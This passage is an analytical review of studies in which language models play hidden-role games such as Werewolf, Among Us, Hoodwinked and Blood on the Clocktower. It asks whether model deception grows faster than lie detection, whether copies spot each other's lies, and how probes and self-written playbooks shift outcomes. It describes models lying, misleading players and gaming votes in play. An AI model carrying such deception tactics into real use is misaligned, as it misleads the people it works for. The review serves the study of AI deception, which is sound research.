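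### When a win does tell us something

Win rates are better evidence of deception in games where votes depend on talk alone. In Werewolf without a Seer, the villagers have little to go on except what people say and how they vote. If werewolves win clearly more often than they would by chance, something in the discussion or the voting must have misled the village. Impostors in Among Us have more ways to win without misleading anyone.

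Elicited beliefs also have a weakness, because a player may report one belief and vote on another. In AmongUs-X's same-model games, the probabilities that models stated and those from the yes-or-no question correlated at only 0.34 over 78,838 pairs, so they can't both be a good record of the belief behind the vote. Depending on the model, the stated probabilities were off by an average of 2 to 18 percentage points, and the yes-or-no probabilities by 20 to 42.

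Mirakhor attributes these errors to small samples and relies on the mixed-model games, where the average error was about two points or less. But in the published counts for those games, only 2% to 6% of the players being judged were impostors, although under the rules the share should be at least a fifth. With so few impostors, a model could look accurate by giving almost everyone a probability near zero.

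Actual votes avoid this problem because they decide the game. In The Traitors, the votes of GPT-4o's faithful players, rather than their defeats, suggested that something had misled them.

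## How deception and detection change with model size

As models grow, the hidden side should win more same-model games if lying improves faster than lie detection, and fewer if detection improves faster. If both improve equally, win rates stay the same, even if the models get much better at both.

Suppose each model has a score d for how well it plays the hidden side and a score m for how well it plays the majority side, while r is the advantage that the rules give the hidden side. In the simplest model,

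log-odds that the hidden side wins = r + d − m.

Suppose that r = 0, an old model has d = m = 0, and a new model has d = m = 1. The new model's hidden side then wins 73% of its games against the old model's majority side, and the old model's hidden side wins 27% against the new model's majority side. When copies of the same model play each other, each side wins half the games, whether the model is old or new.

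Same-model games can therefore show which skill grew faster, but not whether either grew at all. To find that out, researchers have to test each side against an opponent that stays the same. *Hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, an online post, describes a cheap way to do this by setting up GPT-5-mini games with known win rates, then swapping in other models one at a time under pseudonyms. Curvo's three models never faced a common opponent, and neither did the ten in SocialGym's same-model table.

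### Sixteen match-ups in a locked house

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) tested four OpenAI models in every combination of roles. The players are locked in a four-room house and search for a key to get out. One of them is a killer, who can murder anyone in the same room, but anyone else there sees it. After a murder, each survivor makes one short statement. They then all vote at once and banish whoever gets the most votes. The innocent players win by escaping or by banishing the killer.

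In each match-up, one model played the killer and one model played all the innocents, for 50 or 100 games. The table shows how often the innocents banished the killer, with the models ordered from lowest to highest score on standard academic tests. The averages were added for this report.

| Killer | Ada innocents | Curie innocents | GPT-3.5 innocents | GPT-4 innocents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
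| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Average | 30% | 34% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

The newer models were much better than the GPT-3 models both as killers and as innocents. Innocents banished the killer in an average of 57% of games when it was one of the two GPT-3 models, and 30% when it was one of the two newer models. As innocents, the GPT-3 models banished the killer in 32% of games and the newer models in 55%.

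The same-model games, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, show none of this. From the smallest model to the largest, the innocents banished a killer of their own model in 32%, 56%, 43% and 26% of games. The rise and the later fall are both probably too large to be luck, but there is no consistent trend with size, and results from only two or three of the models could suggest one in either direction.

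Grouping the models in pairs shows how the two improvements cancel out.

| Killer banished | GPT-3 innocents | Newer innocents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 killers | 44% | 70% |
| Newer killers | 20% | 40% |

When both sides moved from GPT-3 to the newer models, the rate fell from 44% to 40%, but chance could produce a difference of up to about 10 points. In the formula, the newer models gained about 1.2 as killers and about 1.0 as innocents.

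Nearly all of the improvement came between Curie and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 in either role. GPT-3.5 was also trained for conversation, which may have mattered as much as its size. Long games sometimes exceeded GPT-3's context window, and the program then cut the earliest turns, so GPT-3's innocents may have been missing some of the evidence.

When GPT-4 played both sides, its innocents banished its killers in 26% of games. That is oddly low. GPT-4's innocents banished GPT-3.5's killers in 46% of games, and GPT-3.5's innocents banished GPT-4's killers in 43%, so I would expect a figure near 40%. The difference could be luck, since this is one result out of sixteen.

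### Counting only the killers

O'Gara's main conclusion is that more advanced models are more effective killers, because the more advanced model did better in 18 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison has two models play the killer against the same innocents. Four models form six pairs, and each pair faces four different sets of innocents, which makes 24. For example, when GPT-3.5 played the innocents, they banished Curie's killer in 68% of games and GPT-4's in 43%, so GPT-4, the more advanced model, did better.

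This count holds the innocents fixed and compares killers, so it can't show whether innocents improve too. The same table can also be used to compare innocents with the killer held fixed. The more advanced innocents did better in 20 of those 24 comparisons, slightly more than the more advanced killers did in theirs. O'Gara reports that, on average, the less advanced killer of a pair was banished in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%. Among innocents, the less advanced model banished the killer in an average of 36% of games and the more advanced one in 51%.

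Later papers have mostly repeated the finding about killers. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which moves Among Us into Minecraft, cites *Hoodwinked* for the finding that stronger models deceive better because they are more persuasive. Agarwal and colleagues cited *Hoodwinked* for the claim that GPT-4 lies well but detects lies poorly. But GPT-4 innocents banished GPT-3 killers in 66% and 72% of games, while GPT-3 innocents did so in 32% to 56%.

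### What witnesses and talk contributed

O'Gara also ran games without discussion. GPT-3.5 innocents banished a GPT-3.5 killer in 32% of 100 games without discussion and 43% of 100 games with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For Curie, the rate rose from 33% to 55%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

A rough baseline helps to interpret these numbers. In the example games there are four players, so the first murder leaves the killer and two innocents. If everyone votes at random for one of the other two, the killer leaves only when both innocents pick the killer, which happens a quarter of the time. A witness who always votes correctly raises this to half. About a fifth of murders had a witness, so the innocents should banish the killer in roughly

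0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%

of games without saying a word. That is close to what both models achieved. If the other innocent also heard the witness and always believed them, the figure would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%. GPT-3.5's 43% therefore doesn't require any skill at catching liars, only trust in the right witness. Curie's 55% suggests that its killers also gave themselves away, or that they struck in front of witnesses more often than average.

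Discussion could also make witnesses vote less accurately. Witnesses played by Curie voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% after hearing the killer's denial. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted for the killer, with or without discussion, so witnesses played by the stronger model were at least harder to mislead. With both models, players who hadn't witnessed the murder voted more accurately after discussion, and O'Gara puts the gain at 22 percentage points.

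The killers' improvement seems to have come from talking as well. More advanced killers committed about as many murders per game as less advanced ones (1.40 against 1.38) and were no more careful about witnesses. But players who hadn't seen the murder were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons, while witnesses' votes barely differed. The more advanced killers also let more innocents escape, which helps a killer because fewer voters remain, but that doesn't explain why those who stayed voted less accurately.

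### One seat on a team of five

The ratings by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso seem to contradict this picture of equal growth, because they rose for newer impostors but not for newer crewmates. The gap was especially clear for models trained by reinforcement learning (practising tasks and receiving rewards for success), such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. An earlier version of the study, with 11 models and 810 games, found the same pattern.

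Part of this pattern comes from the size of the teams. Suppose a model improves by 100 rating points in both roles, and a team's rating is the average of its players' ratings. If the model is one of five crewmates, the crew's rating rises by 20 points and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.9%. If it is one of two impostors, the pair's rating rises by 50 points and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57.1%.

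With 18 models and 2,054 games, each model filled about 571 crewmate seats and 228 impostor seats. The margins of error on its win rates are therefore at least 4 points as a crewmate and 6.5 as an impostor. The impostor's gain of 7.1 points would barely be detectable, and the crewmate's gain of 2.9 points would be too small to detect.

The same problem affects Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's chart of impostor ratings against crewmate ratings. Most of the reasoning models lie above a line with a slope of 1 through the average model, on the side of deception. But if both skills grew equally, impostor ratings would rise about two and a half times as fast as crewmate ratings, so a model that was better than average at both skills by the same amount would also lie above the line.

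Detection may still have improved less than deception, since the results are consistent with anything from no improvement to equal improvement. Some of the impostors' improvement may also have been in killing and surviving, as Mirakhor's correlations suggest.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the earlier version, is that models' training data contains a lot of text about Among Us, including that impostors are supposed to lie. The reader suggested replacing the names of the game and its roles with neutral ones. Larger models have probably memorized more of that text, so their skill as impostors may come partly from what they learned about this particular game.

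### Whole teams of copies in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complicated. Every player has a role, usually with a special power. The evil team is a Demon, who kills at night, and helpers called minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Good players get far more information than ordinary villagers do in Werewolf, but some of it is false even when nobody is lying. For example, the Empath normally learns how many of its neighbours are evil, but a poisoned Empath can get the wrong number.

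In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had copies of one model play the whole good team and copies of another play the whole evil team, so a better detective had no weaker teammates to hold it back. After 386 games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That gap corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

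Astra's 92% win rate against Opus 4.6 combines its games as good and as evil. If the two models play each side equally often, 92% is the average of Astra's win rates on the two sides. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so neither can be below 84%. Astra's evil team would then fool Opus 4.6's good team in at least 84% of games, and its good team would catch Opus 4.6's evil team at least that often. Unless the rules favour one side very heavily, Astra is much better than Opus 4.6 at both deception and detection.

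Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a summary of the results on a web-hosting company's blog, compares two OpenAI models. Astra was rated 580 points above GPT-5.4, which was released in March. That gap implies that Astra would win about 97% of games against GPT-5.4, and well over 90% in each role. OpenAI's models therefore improved greatly in both roles in six months, though these percentages come from a rating formula, and an overall rating doesn't show which role improved more.

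According to Blanco, OpenAI's models outperform Anthropic's mainly when playing on the good side, because they are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The two companies' models are nearly equal as liars. This compares companies rather than older and newer models, but it shows that a model can outperform its rivals by being better at detecting deception.

One of Patel's examples shows how good play can backfire against a skilled opponent. Astra played evil, and its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A minion called the Baron, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players, copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the Baron. The real Undertaker, whose power reveals the role of an executed player, then confirmed that the Baron had been evil. The good team was right to trust the Undertaker,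 but this made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and evil won.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one minion had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined the accusers instead of defending the Demon. She also got them to agree that if the game continued after the execution, they should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint makes evil win immediately.

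### Separate win rates for good and evil

Clocktower Radio, a website with a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, separates the two roles by having one model play the whole good team and another play the whole evil team. The models then swap teams for a second game. The leaderboard has 25 entries, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

The good side won 60% of all games, so a model's win rates as good and as evil have different baselines. Models that win more often as good also tend to win more often as evil, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 25 entries. Within a family, the larger model tends to do better in both roles, as the following pairs show.

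| Smaller and larger model | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (low), Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51%, 82% | 36%, 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (low) | 54%, 75% | 23%, 46% |
| GPT-5 mini (medium), GPT-5.2 (medium) | 59%, 76% | 38%, 63% |
| Mistral Small 4, Mistral Large 4 | 16%, 32% | 19%, 20% |

(The words in brackets are reasoning settings. In the Claude and GPT pairs, the larger model is also newer.)

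On average, the larger model's win rate was 21 percentage points higher as good and 17 points higher as evil. Each win rate is based on 25 to 82 games, so the four-point difference between these averages is too small to be meaningful. The table doesn't support the idea that size helps liars more than detectives.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso linked reasoning to deception, and the leaderboard also allows a cleaner check of reasoning's effect because it lists five models with both less and more reasoning. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast's win rate rose from 54% to 69% as a good player and from 29% to 37% as an evil one. Across all five models, more reasoning raised win rates by an average of 10 points for good players and 9 for evil players. The results varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in both roles with more reasoning.

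Some models do much better in one role than in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 won 13% of its games as good and 37% as evil. Between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, the win rate as evil rose from 42% to 74%, while the win rate as good rose from 64% to 76%. A study of the Kimi models alone would have supported the view that lying improves faster than lie detection.

The set-up may favour the good team. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the program makes every model consider several possible explanations of the evidence before it acts, because models had previously treated the game more as a story than as a puzzle. Both teams do this, but it is most of what a player on the good team has to do. The prompts and settings may also explain why GPT-5.4 ranks slightly above Opus 4.6 here but well below it in Patel's games.

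### Ratings for wolves and villagers

Foaster, a French startup, rates models separately as wolves and as villagers in a six-player version of Werewolf with a Seer, a Witch and an elected mayor who breaks ties. In its first tournament, each of seven models played ten matches against every other model. GPT-5 came first. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it won 96.7% of its matches, which works out to 58 of 60.

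Foaster balanced the roles in each series, so GPT-5 played about 30 games as the wolves and 30 as the villagers. It lost at most two in either role. This shows more clearly than a high overall rating that the leading model of 2025 was almost unbeatable on both sides, at least against these opponents.

Among the other models, wolf ratings don't simply rise with model strength. Grok 4 has 1,134 points and its faster version, Grok 4 Fast, has 1,242, a gap that would give the faster version about 65% of the wins. Foaster's account suggests that Grok 4 lied more forcefully and was easier to catch. Foaster says Grok 4's two wolves attacked together with nearly identical arguments, which careful villagers noticed, while Grok 4 Fast kept quiet and let the villagers make mistakes.

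Google's January 2026 Werewolf leaderboard ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash second. It gives each model only one overall rating, so it can't show whether either model gained more as a werewolf or as a villager.

### Scripted murders

In scripted murder-mystery games, the murderer has a detailed story to hide and the other players have detailed stories to compare. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, had language models play *jubensha*, a Chinese form of the game with several rounds of discussion. The civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and ran four scripts with four or five players each.

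The researchers evaluated the players by asking them 720 factual questions about the case. They consider win rates a poor measure, especially when language models play both sides, because a win doesn't show how much the players understood. Players without a memory of the conversation correctly answered 31% of the questions about other characters' scripts. Players with a searchable memory and two procedures for giving fuller and more accurate answers got 50% right.

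The best-equipped players answered questions from the murderer's script correctly about as often as those from other civilians' scripts (51% and 50%). Many of these questions were about harmless facts, such as who somebody's brother works for, so the murderer had no reason to hide every answer.

The set-up also makes lying harder. One procedure adds relevant facts from a player's script to the answer, and the other checks the answer against the script and generates a new one if too little of it is true. Wu and colleagues describe these as general procedures for the players and make no exception for the murderer. A murderer who follows them has to volunteer details and can hardly invent an alibi. The comparison also varies these procedures rather than the size of the model, so it provides little evidence about whether lying or detection improves faster as models get larger.

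### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies isolates the effect of size, because the larger models were also newer, trained differently, or made by different companies. A clean test would use O'Gara's design but hold training constant, with a single family of models in, say, five sizes. Each team would consist of copies of one model, and every size would play the hidden side against every size on the majority side. That gives 25 match-ups, five of them with the same model on both sides.

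The game should be a version of Werewolf in which the program picks the night's victims at random, so that werewolves can't win by choosing victims well. Half of the games could include a Seer, to separate skill at judging talk from skill at sharing a reliable fact. Neutral role names would limit what models can recall from their training data, and pseudonyms would hide which model is playing. Each match-up also needs games without discussion, as in SocialGym, and a record of who voted for whom.

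If the werewolves' score d rises faster with model size than the villagers' score m, lying is improving faster than detection, and werewolves should win more of the same-model games. If m rises faster, they should win fewer. If size helps werewolves just as much in games without discussion, their advantage probably doesn't come from what they say.

The number of games matters as much as the design. Suppose werewolves win 50% of same-model games with the smallest model and 57% with the largest, which would mean that deception improved by 50 rating points more than detection. A study would need about 760 games with each of these two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. O'Gara ran 50 or 100 games per match-up. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, or roughly $50 each, and at that price these two match-ups alone would cost close to $80,000.

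## Whether sharing weights helps a copy spot a lie

If a game's odds depend only on how well each side plays, a werewolf has the same chance against a village of its own copies as against a village of another model that plays equally well. Sharing weights would matter in itself only if copies did better or worse against each other than their skills predict, and there are arguments for either result.

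### Knowing your own tricks

A copy can consider what it would have said in the suspected liar's place. Suppose Dov and Ben are copies of a model that, when accused, immediately accuses its accuser 60% of the time as a werewolf and 10% of the time as a villager. Dov initially thinks Ben is equally likely to be either. If Ben is accused and immediately accuses his accuser, the odds that he is a werewolf become six to one, a probability of 86%. Dov might get the two rates roughly right by considering what he would do in each role, while a different model would have to guess them.

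But the lying copy in Ben's seat can also work out how an innocent copy would answer, and say exactly that. If it did this perfectly, Dov would learn nothing from its answer.

Copies may also fool each other unusually easily. If a model overlooks a contradiction in its own speech, its copy will probably overlook it too. A copy may also accept an argument because it would have made the same one. Neither effect requires the copies to recognise each other.

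In games that mix models, a difference in style can reveal the werewolves. Copies of one model don't have this cue when they play each other, so they can seem worse at detecting lies even when they aren't.

### The Werewolf Arena tournament

That shortcut may have affected the tournament that Bailis and colleagues ran in 2024 with three Gemini and three GPT models. Within each family, every pair of models played ten games, with sides swapped for half of them, and each model also played five games against copies of itself. The two best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played a ten-game final.

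In the same-model games, every model except GPT-3.5 had a near-even win rate, meaning two or three wins out of five. A villager side with a true 50% chance of winning would get such a result 63% of the time, and one with a true chance of only 20% would still get it about a quarter of the time, so these games provide little evidence about any single model.

In the final, both models seemed to detect the difference in style and identify the other team. GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.1 times per round, compared with 1.8 for Gemini's, and often made indirect remarks such as "did anyone else notice how Mason seemed particularly keen on proving himself". But GPT-4's villagers also spoke more than Gemini's, 6.3 times per round compared with 4.9. Frequent talking was therefore a sign that a player was GPT-4, whatever its role, and it could expose the werewolves only because GPT-4 was playing all of them.

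### Mini-Mafia and its formula

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reports a much larger set of games and gives a formula that predicts who wins them. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager, chosen at random, and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote once. The detective knows who the mafioso is, so the outcome depends on whether the remaining villager believes the detective or the mafioso.

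The formula is

logit(p) = v × (m − d),

where p is the mafia's chance of winning and logit(p) is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number m measures how well a model deceives as the mafioso, and d measures how well it gets the truth across as the detective. (Here m is the liar's score, whereas in the earlier formula it was the majority side's.) The number v measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two.

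With invented values of m = 0.5, d = 1.5 and v = 1, the log-odds are −1 and the mafia wins 27% of games. If the villager is more responsive, with v = 2, the mafia wins only 12%. If v is 0, or if m and d are equal, the villager effectively guesses and the mafia wins half the time. A villager with a negative v would tend to side with the less convincing speaker.

The score v measures how reliably a villager sides with the better speaker, which isn't quite the same as detecting lies. If the mafioso is the better speaker, with m = 1.5 and d = 0.5, the mafia wins 73% of games against a villager with v = 1 and 88% against one with v = 2. In these games the better speaker was usually the detective, since the mafia won only 35% overall.

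Costa and Vicente tested ten models in 140 combinations, with 100 games per combination. They repeatedly fitted the formula to 112 of the combinations and used it to predict the other 28. The average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for a simple baseline, so the predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points instead of 18. Their published win counts show that 0.0312 is the error from always guessing the overall average, although they describe the baseline as always guessing 50%, which would be easier to beat.

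Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with a detection accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, at 50.6%, which is about chance. In one game, a detective named Diana said at once that she had investigated Bob and he was the mafioso. Claude's villager told her, "your certainty is compelling", said it was leaning toward believing her, and then voted her out.

### Predicting the games between copies

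The 14,000 games include 500 in which one model filled every seat, 100 for each of five models. Costa and Vicente don't discuss these games separately, but the games allow a direct test of whether sharing weights affects lie detection.

In one part of the experiment, the mafioso and the detective were copies of one model, and each of the ten models played the villager in turn. According to the formula, the mafia's log-odds are the villager's v multiplied by the speakers' m − d. The 45 combinations with a different model as the villager are enough to estimate both numbers. The product of the two numbers predicts the mafia's log-odds when the villager is a third copy, if sharing weights has no effect of its own.

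| Mafia wins per 100 games among copies | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29 | 35 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 13 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 54 |
| Average | 34 | 33 |

(For GPT-5 Mini, another published table implies 28 wins instead of 35.)

If copies were good at recognising each other's lies, the mafia should have won less often than predicted with most of the models. It won less often with three and more often with two, and chance could explain each difference. On average, the actual and predicted win rates differ by about one point. So few games can't rule out an effect of five or six points in either direction, but a large one is unlikely.

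However, the third copy resembles both the liar and the detective, so a tendency to believe anyone who talks like itself could cancel out. Comparing games in which only two players share a model helps with this problem. The next table covers only the five models that played games entirely among copies. In every row, each model plays each role equally often.

| Players running on the same model | Games | Mafia wins |
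|---|---|---|
| Villager and detective | 2,000 | 31% |
| Villager and mafioso | 2,000 | 33% |
| Mafioso and detective | 2,000 | 35% |
| All three | 500 | 33% |

The mafia did two points worse when the villager was a copy of the mafioso than when the villager was a different model from both speakers. That gap could be due to chance, but if models found their own reasoning especially persuasive, the mafia should have done best in the first case.

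The mafia did worst when the villager and the detective were copies of one model and the mafioso was a different model, so that the difference in style pointed to the mafioso. The four-point gap between that row and the third is probably not due to chance, but it may not be due to style either. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager of the five and a very good detective, while Mistral 7B was the worst at both. Giving both roles to the same model therefore pairs the best villager with a strong detective, and the formula multiplies the two advantages.

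Speaking order mattered more than style, even if style explains the whole gap. The town won 72% of games when the detective spoke last, compared with 65% overall.

Mini-Mafia may be too short to show some effects of shared weights. Messages have at most 200 characters, so a copy sees little of another's reasoning, and the game is hardly long enough for contradictions to build up in a liar's story. The five models are also well behind the current best.

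### Copies in Minecraft

*Lies We Can See* uses longer games, in which two impostors and six crewmates move around a Minecraft map. Each of 12 models played the impostors against every model's crew, including a crew of its own copies. The researchers ran each match-up twice with each of four combinations of memory and planning aids, for a total of 1,152 games.

| Crew's aids | Impostors' aids | Impostor wins, all games | Impostor wins, copies only |
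|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on each player, step-by-step planning | Same as crew | 59.0% | 50% |
| Notes on each player, step-by-step planning | Plain memory, long-term planning | 47.2% | 50% |
| Plain memory, long-term planning | Same as crew | 51.7% | 38% |
| Plain memory, long-term planning | Plain memory, step-by-step planning | 59.7% | 54% |

The impostors did worse among copies in three of the four rows, but each figure for copies comes from only 24 games, two per model. The 14-point gap in the third row amounts to about three wins, since the impostors won nine games (38%) and about 12 wins would have matched the overall rate. *Lies We Can See* attributes the rise from 38% to 54% between the last two rows to the impostors' different planning, but that rise is four more wins.

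Across all the rows, impostors won 46 of 96 games among copies, or 48%, compared with 55% of games between different models. The margin of error on that difference is about ten points, so it could be luck. The difference was in the opposite direction in O'Gara's Hoodwinked games, where innocents banished the killer in an average of 39% of games when the killer was their own copy and about 45% when it wasn't, though this could also be luck.

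A real gap in Minecraft wouldn't necessarily mean that copies were better at spotting lies, because crews can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone. The researchers also ran 192 games entirely among copies, half with GPT-4.1-mini and half with Qwen3.6-27B. The crews won 98 games by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both impostors. All seven were Qwen3.6-27B games.

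### From 89% to 37%

In He and colleagues' SocialGym, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as werewolf against other models but only 37% against copies of itself. This difference doesn't by itself show that the copies detected each other's lies.

GPT-5-mini's villagers were very good against every model, though. Other models' werewolves won only 4% of their games against them, compared with 56% for werewolves across all pairs of models.

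In log-odds, 56% is 0.2, 89% is 2.1 and 4% is −3.2. GPT-5-mini's werewolves were therefore 1.9 above the average, and its villagers pushed their opponents 3.4 below it. If only skill matters, the log-odds for copies should be about

0.2 + 1.9 − 3.4 = −1.3,

which is a win rate of 21%. The actual 37% is higher, so the strength of the opponents is more than enough to explain the drop.

This estimate is rough because the villagers' 96% win rate comes from only 27 games. If they had won 24 instead of 26, the prediction for copies would be 44%. The observed 37% lies between the two predictions, and explaining it doesn't require a special ability to recognise one's own lies.

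### What a lie looks like in text

A copy could recognise its own lies only if they contained some detectable sign. Cui and colleagues found several differences between ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers in their Chinese games, but most are small. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, each by about 0.07 per 100 words, or roughly one extra word in 1,400. The game's platform cuts each speech off at 240 characters, so a listener would need many speeches to hear one extra word.

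Three human raters who didn't know the speakers' roles saw clearer differences in 392 speeches. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated werewolves 0.42 higher for over-explaining and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Given one speech and a few labelled examples from the same speaker model, five language models identified the speaker's side correctly in 60.8% to 70.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

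Some of these signs may have little to do with lying. A simple text classifier could tell Seers and other specialists from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, although both are on the same side, because they have different things to talk about. Cui and colleagues also couldn't test whether judges do better on models from their own family, because they had only one judge from each family.

The role prompt seems to change how a model writes. In one experiment, six models wrote the next speech at 200 moments from real games, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to talk like a villager. The werewolf speeches had 0.16 more certainty words per 100 words than the villager speeches, about twice the difference in real games. A copy might know this habit because it has the same one, but to detect it in another copy, it would still need far more text than one debate provides.

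Findings differ even on what form the lies take. Most of the deception that Milkowski and Weninger found in Among Us was equivocation. In the 192 Minecraft games among copies, equivocation made up about 1% of the spoken deception and false claims 92%. Labeling probably explains much of the difference, because *Lies We Can See* counts any accusation against an innocent player as a false claim.

*Lies We Can See* also comes closest to testing whether a model is better at spotting deception by its own copies. The researchers had Qwen3.6-27B label deceptive acts in game logs and measured how well its labels agreed with people's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen scored 0.71 on GPT-4.1-mini's games and 0.62 on its own. Kimi-K2.5, an unrelated model, scored 0.66 on the Qwen games, so Qwen showed no advantage with its own copies. But the comparison included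 only two Qwen games, and the judges knew who the impostors were, so it didn't test whether they could discover deception without being told who the impostors were.

### Whole transcripts and single messages

Kao and colleagues studied Mafia games played by GPT-4o. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an older model from the same company, read transcripts of these games and of games between people. It correctly named at least one mafioso in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do.

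A gap of six points, based on 35 games by GPT-4o and 28 by people, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so random guesses would also do better there, at 40.3% against 37.8%. Accounting for this leaves a gap of about four points. By the fourth day, the order had reversed, though only 17 games lasted that long. The transcripts also differed greatly in length, with about 30,000 words per GPT-4o game and about 430 per human game.

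GPT-4-Turbo did not find GPT-4o's mafiosi easier to spot than human ones, which suggests that being related to the liar doesn't help much. But GPT-4o may be a better liar than the humans, which would hide the advantage. Testing an unrelated model on the same transcripts could separate the two effects. If GPT-4-Turbo did better than the unrelated model on GPT-4o's games but not on the human ones, that would suggest that being related does help.

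A model can also become less suspicious when it sees more of a conversation. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 2,384 messages from 20 Avalon games between people. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% when it was given each message by itself to 69.5% when it was also given all the earlier messages in the game.

Even after this large gain in accuracy, the model did worse than it would have by calling every message honest, because 82% of them were. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of honest messages and the share of deceptive messages that the model labels correctly. It rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%, where 50% is chance.

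Without the history, Gemini recognised about 30% of the honest messages and 74% of the deceptive ones. With it, Gemini recognised about 79% and 26%. The model had switched from labelling most messages deceptive to labelling most of them honest, and was hardly any better at telling the two apart. Clay and colleagues note the decline in identifying deceptive messages, and they also found the messages hard to label themselves.

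These lies show that a model may struggle to judge whether one message is a lie even when it has the whole conversation, but because humans told them, they can't show how well a copy would detect another copy's lies. Villagers in Werewolf can at least compare two players' claims and check them against the votes, which doesn't depend on recognising a lie by its wording.

### Signs that other players cannot see

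A lie may leave clearer signs inside the model than in its text. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. *Lies We Can See* notes that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso could detect deception in Among Us from this internal activity.

Another player can't see such signs, even if it is a copy. The copy playing Dov also doesn't reproduce them when it reads Ben's speech, because its prompt gives it the role of a villager, not a werewolf.

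Researchers could, however, let one side see the probe's readings. They would start with a same-model game in which each side wins about half the time, then add the probe's score for each statement to the villagers' prompts. The two sides would still have equal skills, so a change in the win rate would show how much the lie detector helps players who must decide how far to trust it. A second group of villagers should get random scores, because simply seeing a number may change how players vote.

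Even a good detector would leave plenty of doubt. Suppose that it flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest statements, that half of a werewolf's statements are lies, and that villagers never lie. The detector would then flag 45% of werewolves' statements and 10% of villagers'. If two of the six other players are werewolves and everyone speaks equally often, the probability that a flagged statement came from a werewolf is

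(1/3 × 0.45) / (1/3 × 0.45 + 2/3 × 0.10) = 0.69.

If the detector raised the villagers' win rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The same design could test the effect of shared weights directly. A model that reads only the public transcript would replace the probe and advise the villagers. This adviser would be another copy of the players' model in half of the games, and a different model that is equally good at reading other models' games in the other half. If shared weights help a model detect its copies' lies, the villagers should win more often with the copy's advice.

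## How training and advice shift the balance between copies

In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of their games against copies of the same model. When He and colleagues added a strategy text written by GPT-5-mini itself to the werewolves' prompts, their win rate rose to 67%. Both sides still had the same weights, so the balance between liar and detector depends on the prompt as well as the model. Training can shift it further.

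### A playbook for one side

GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolf against itself, then read the records and results and wrote a playbook of advice for itself. In the test games, every player on one side had this playbook at the start of its prompt, and the other side had no advice. He and colleagues ran 60 games with advised werewolves and 60 with advised villagers, starting from the same deals as the games without advice. They tested other kinds of text in the same way.

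| Text given to one side | Werewolves' wins when advised | Villagers' wins when advised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 63% |
| Playbook from ten practice games | 67% | 72% |
| Playbook from the rules alone | 18% | 40% |
| General advice, written without seeing any game | 43% | 52% |
| Lessons from its latest defeats | 40% | 58% |

With 60 games per cell, the werewolves' gain of 30 points is much too large to be luck, but the villagers' gain of nine points could be luck. He and colleagues didn't play games where both sides had the playbook. If the two gains offset each other in log-odds, as the liar's and the detective's skills do in the Mini-Mafia formula, the werewolves would win about 57% of such games, still clearly more than the 37% they won when neither side had it.

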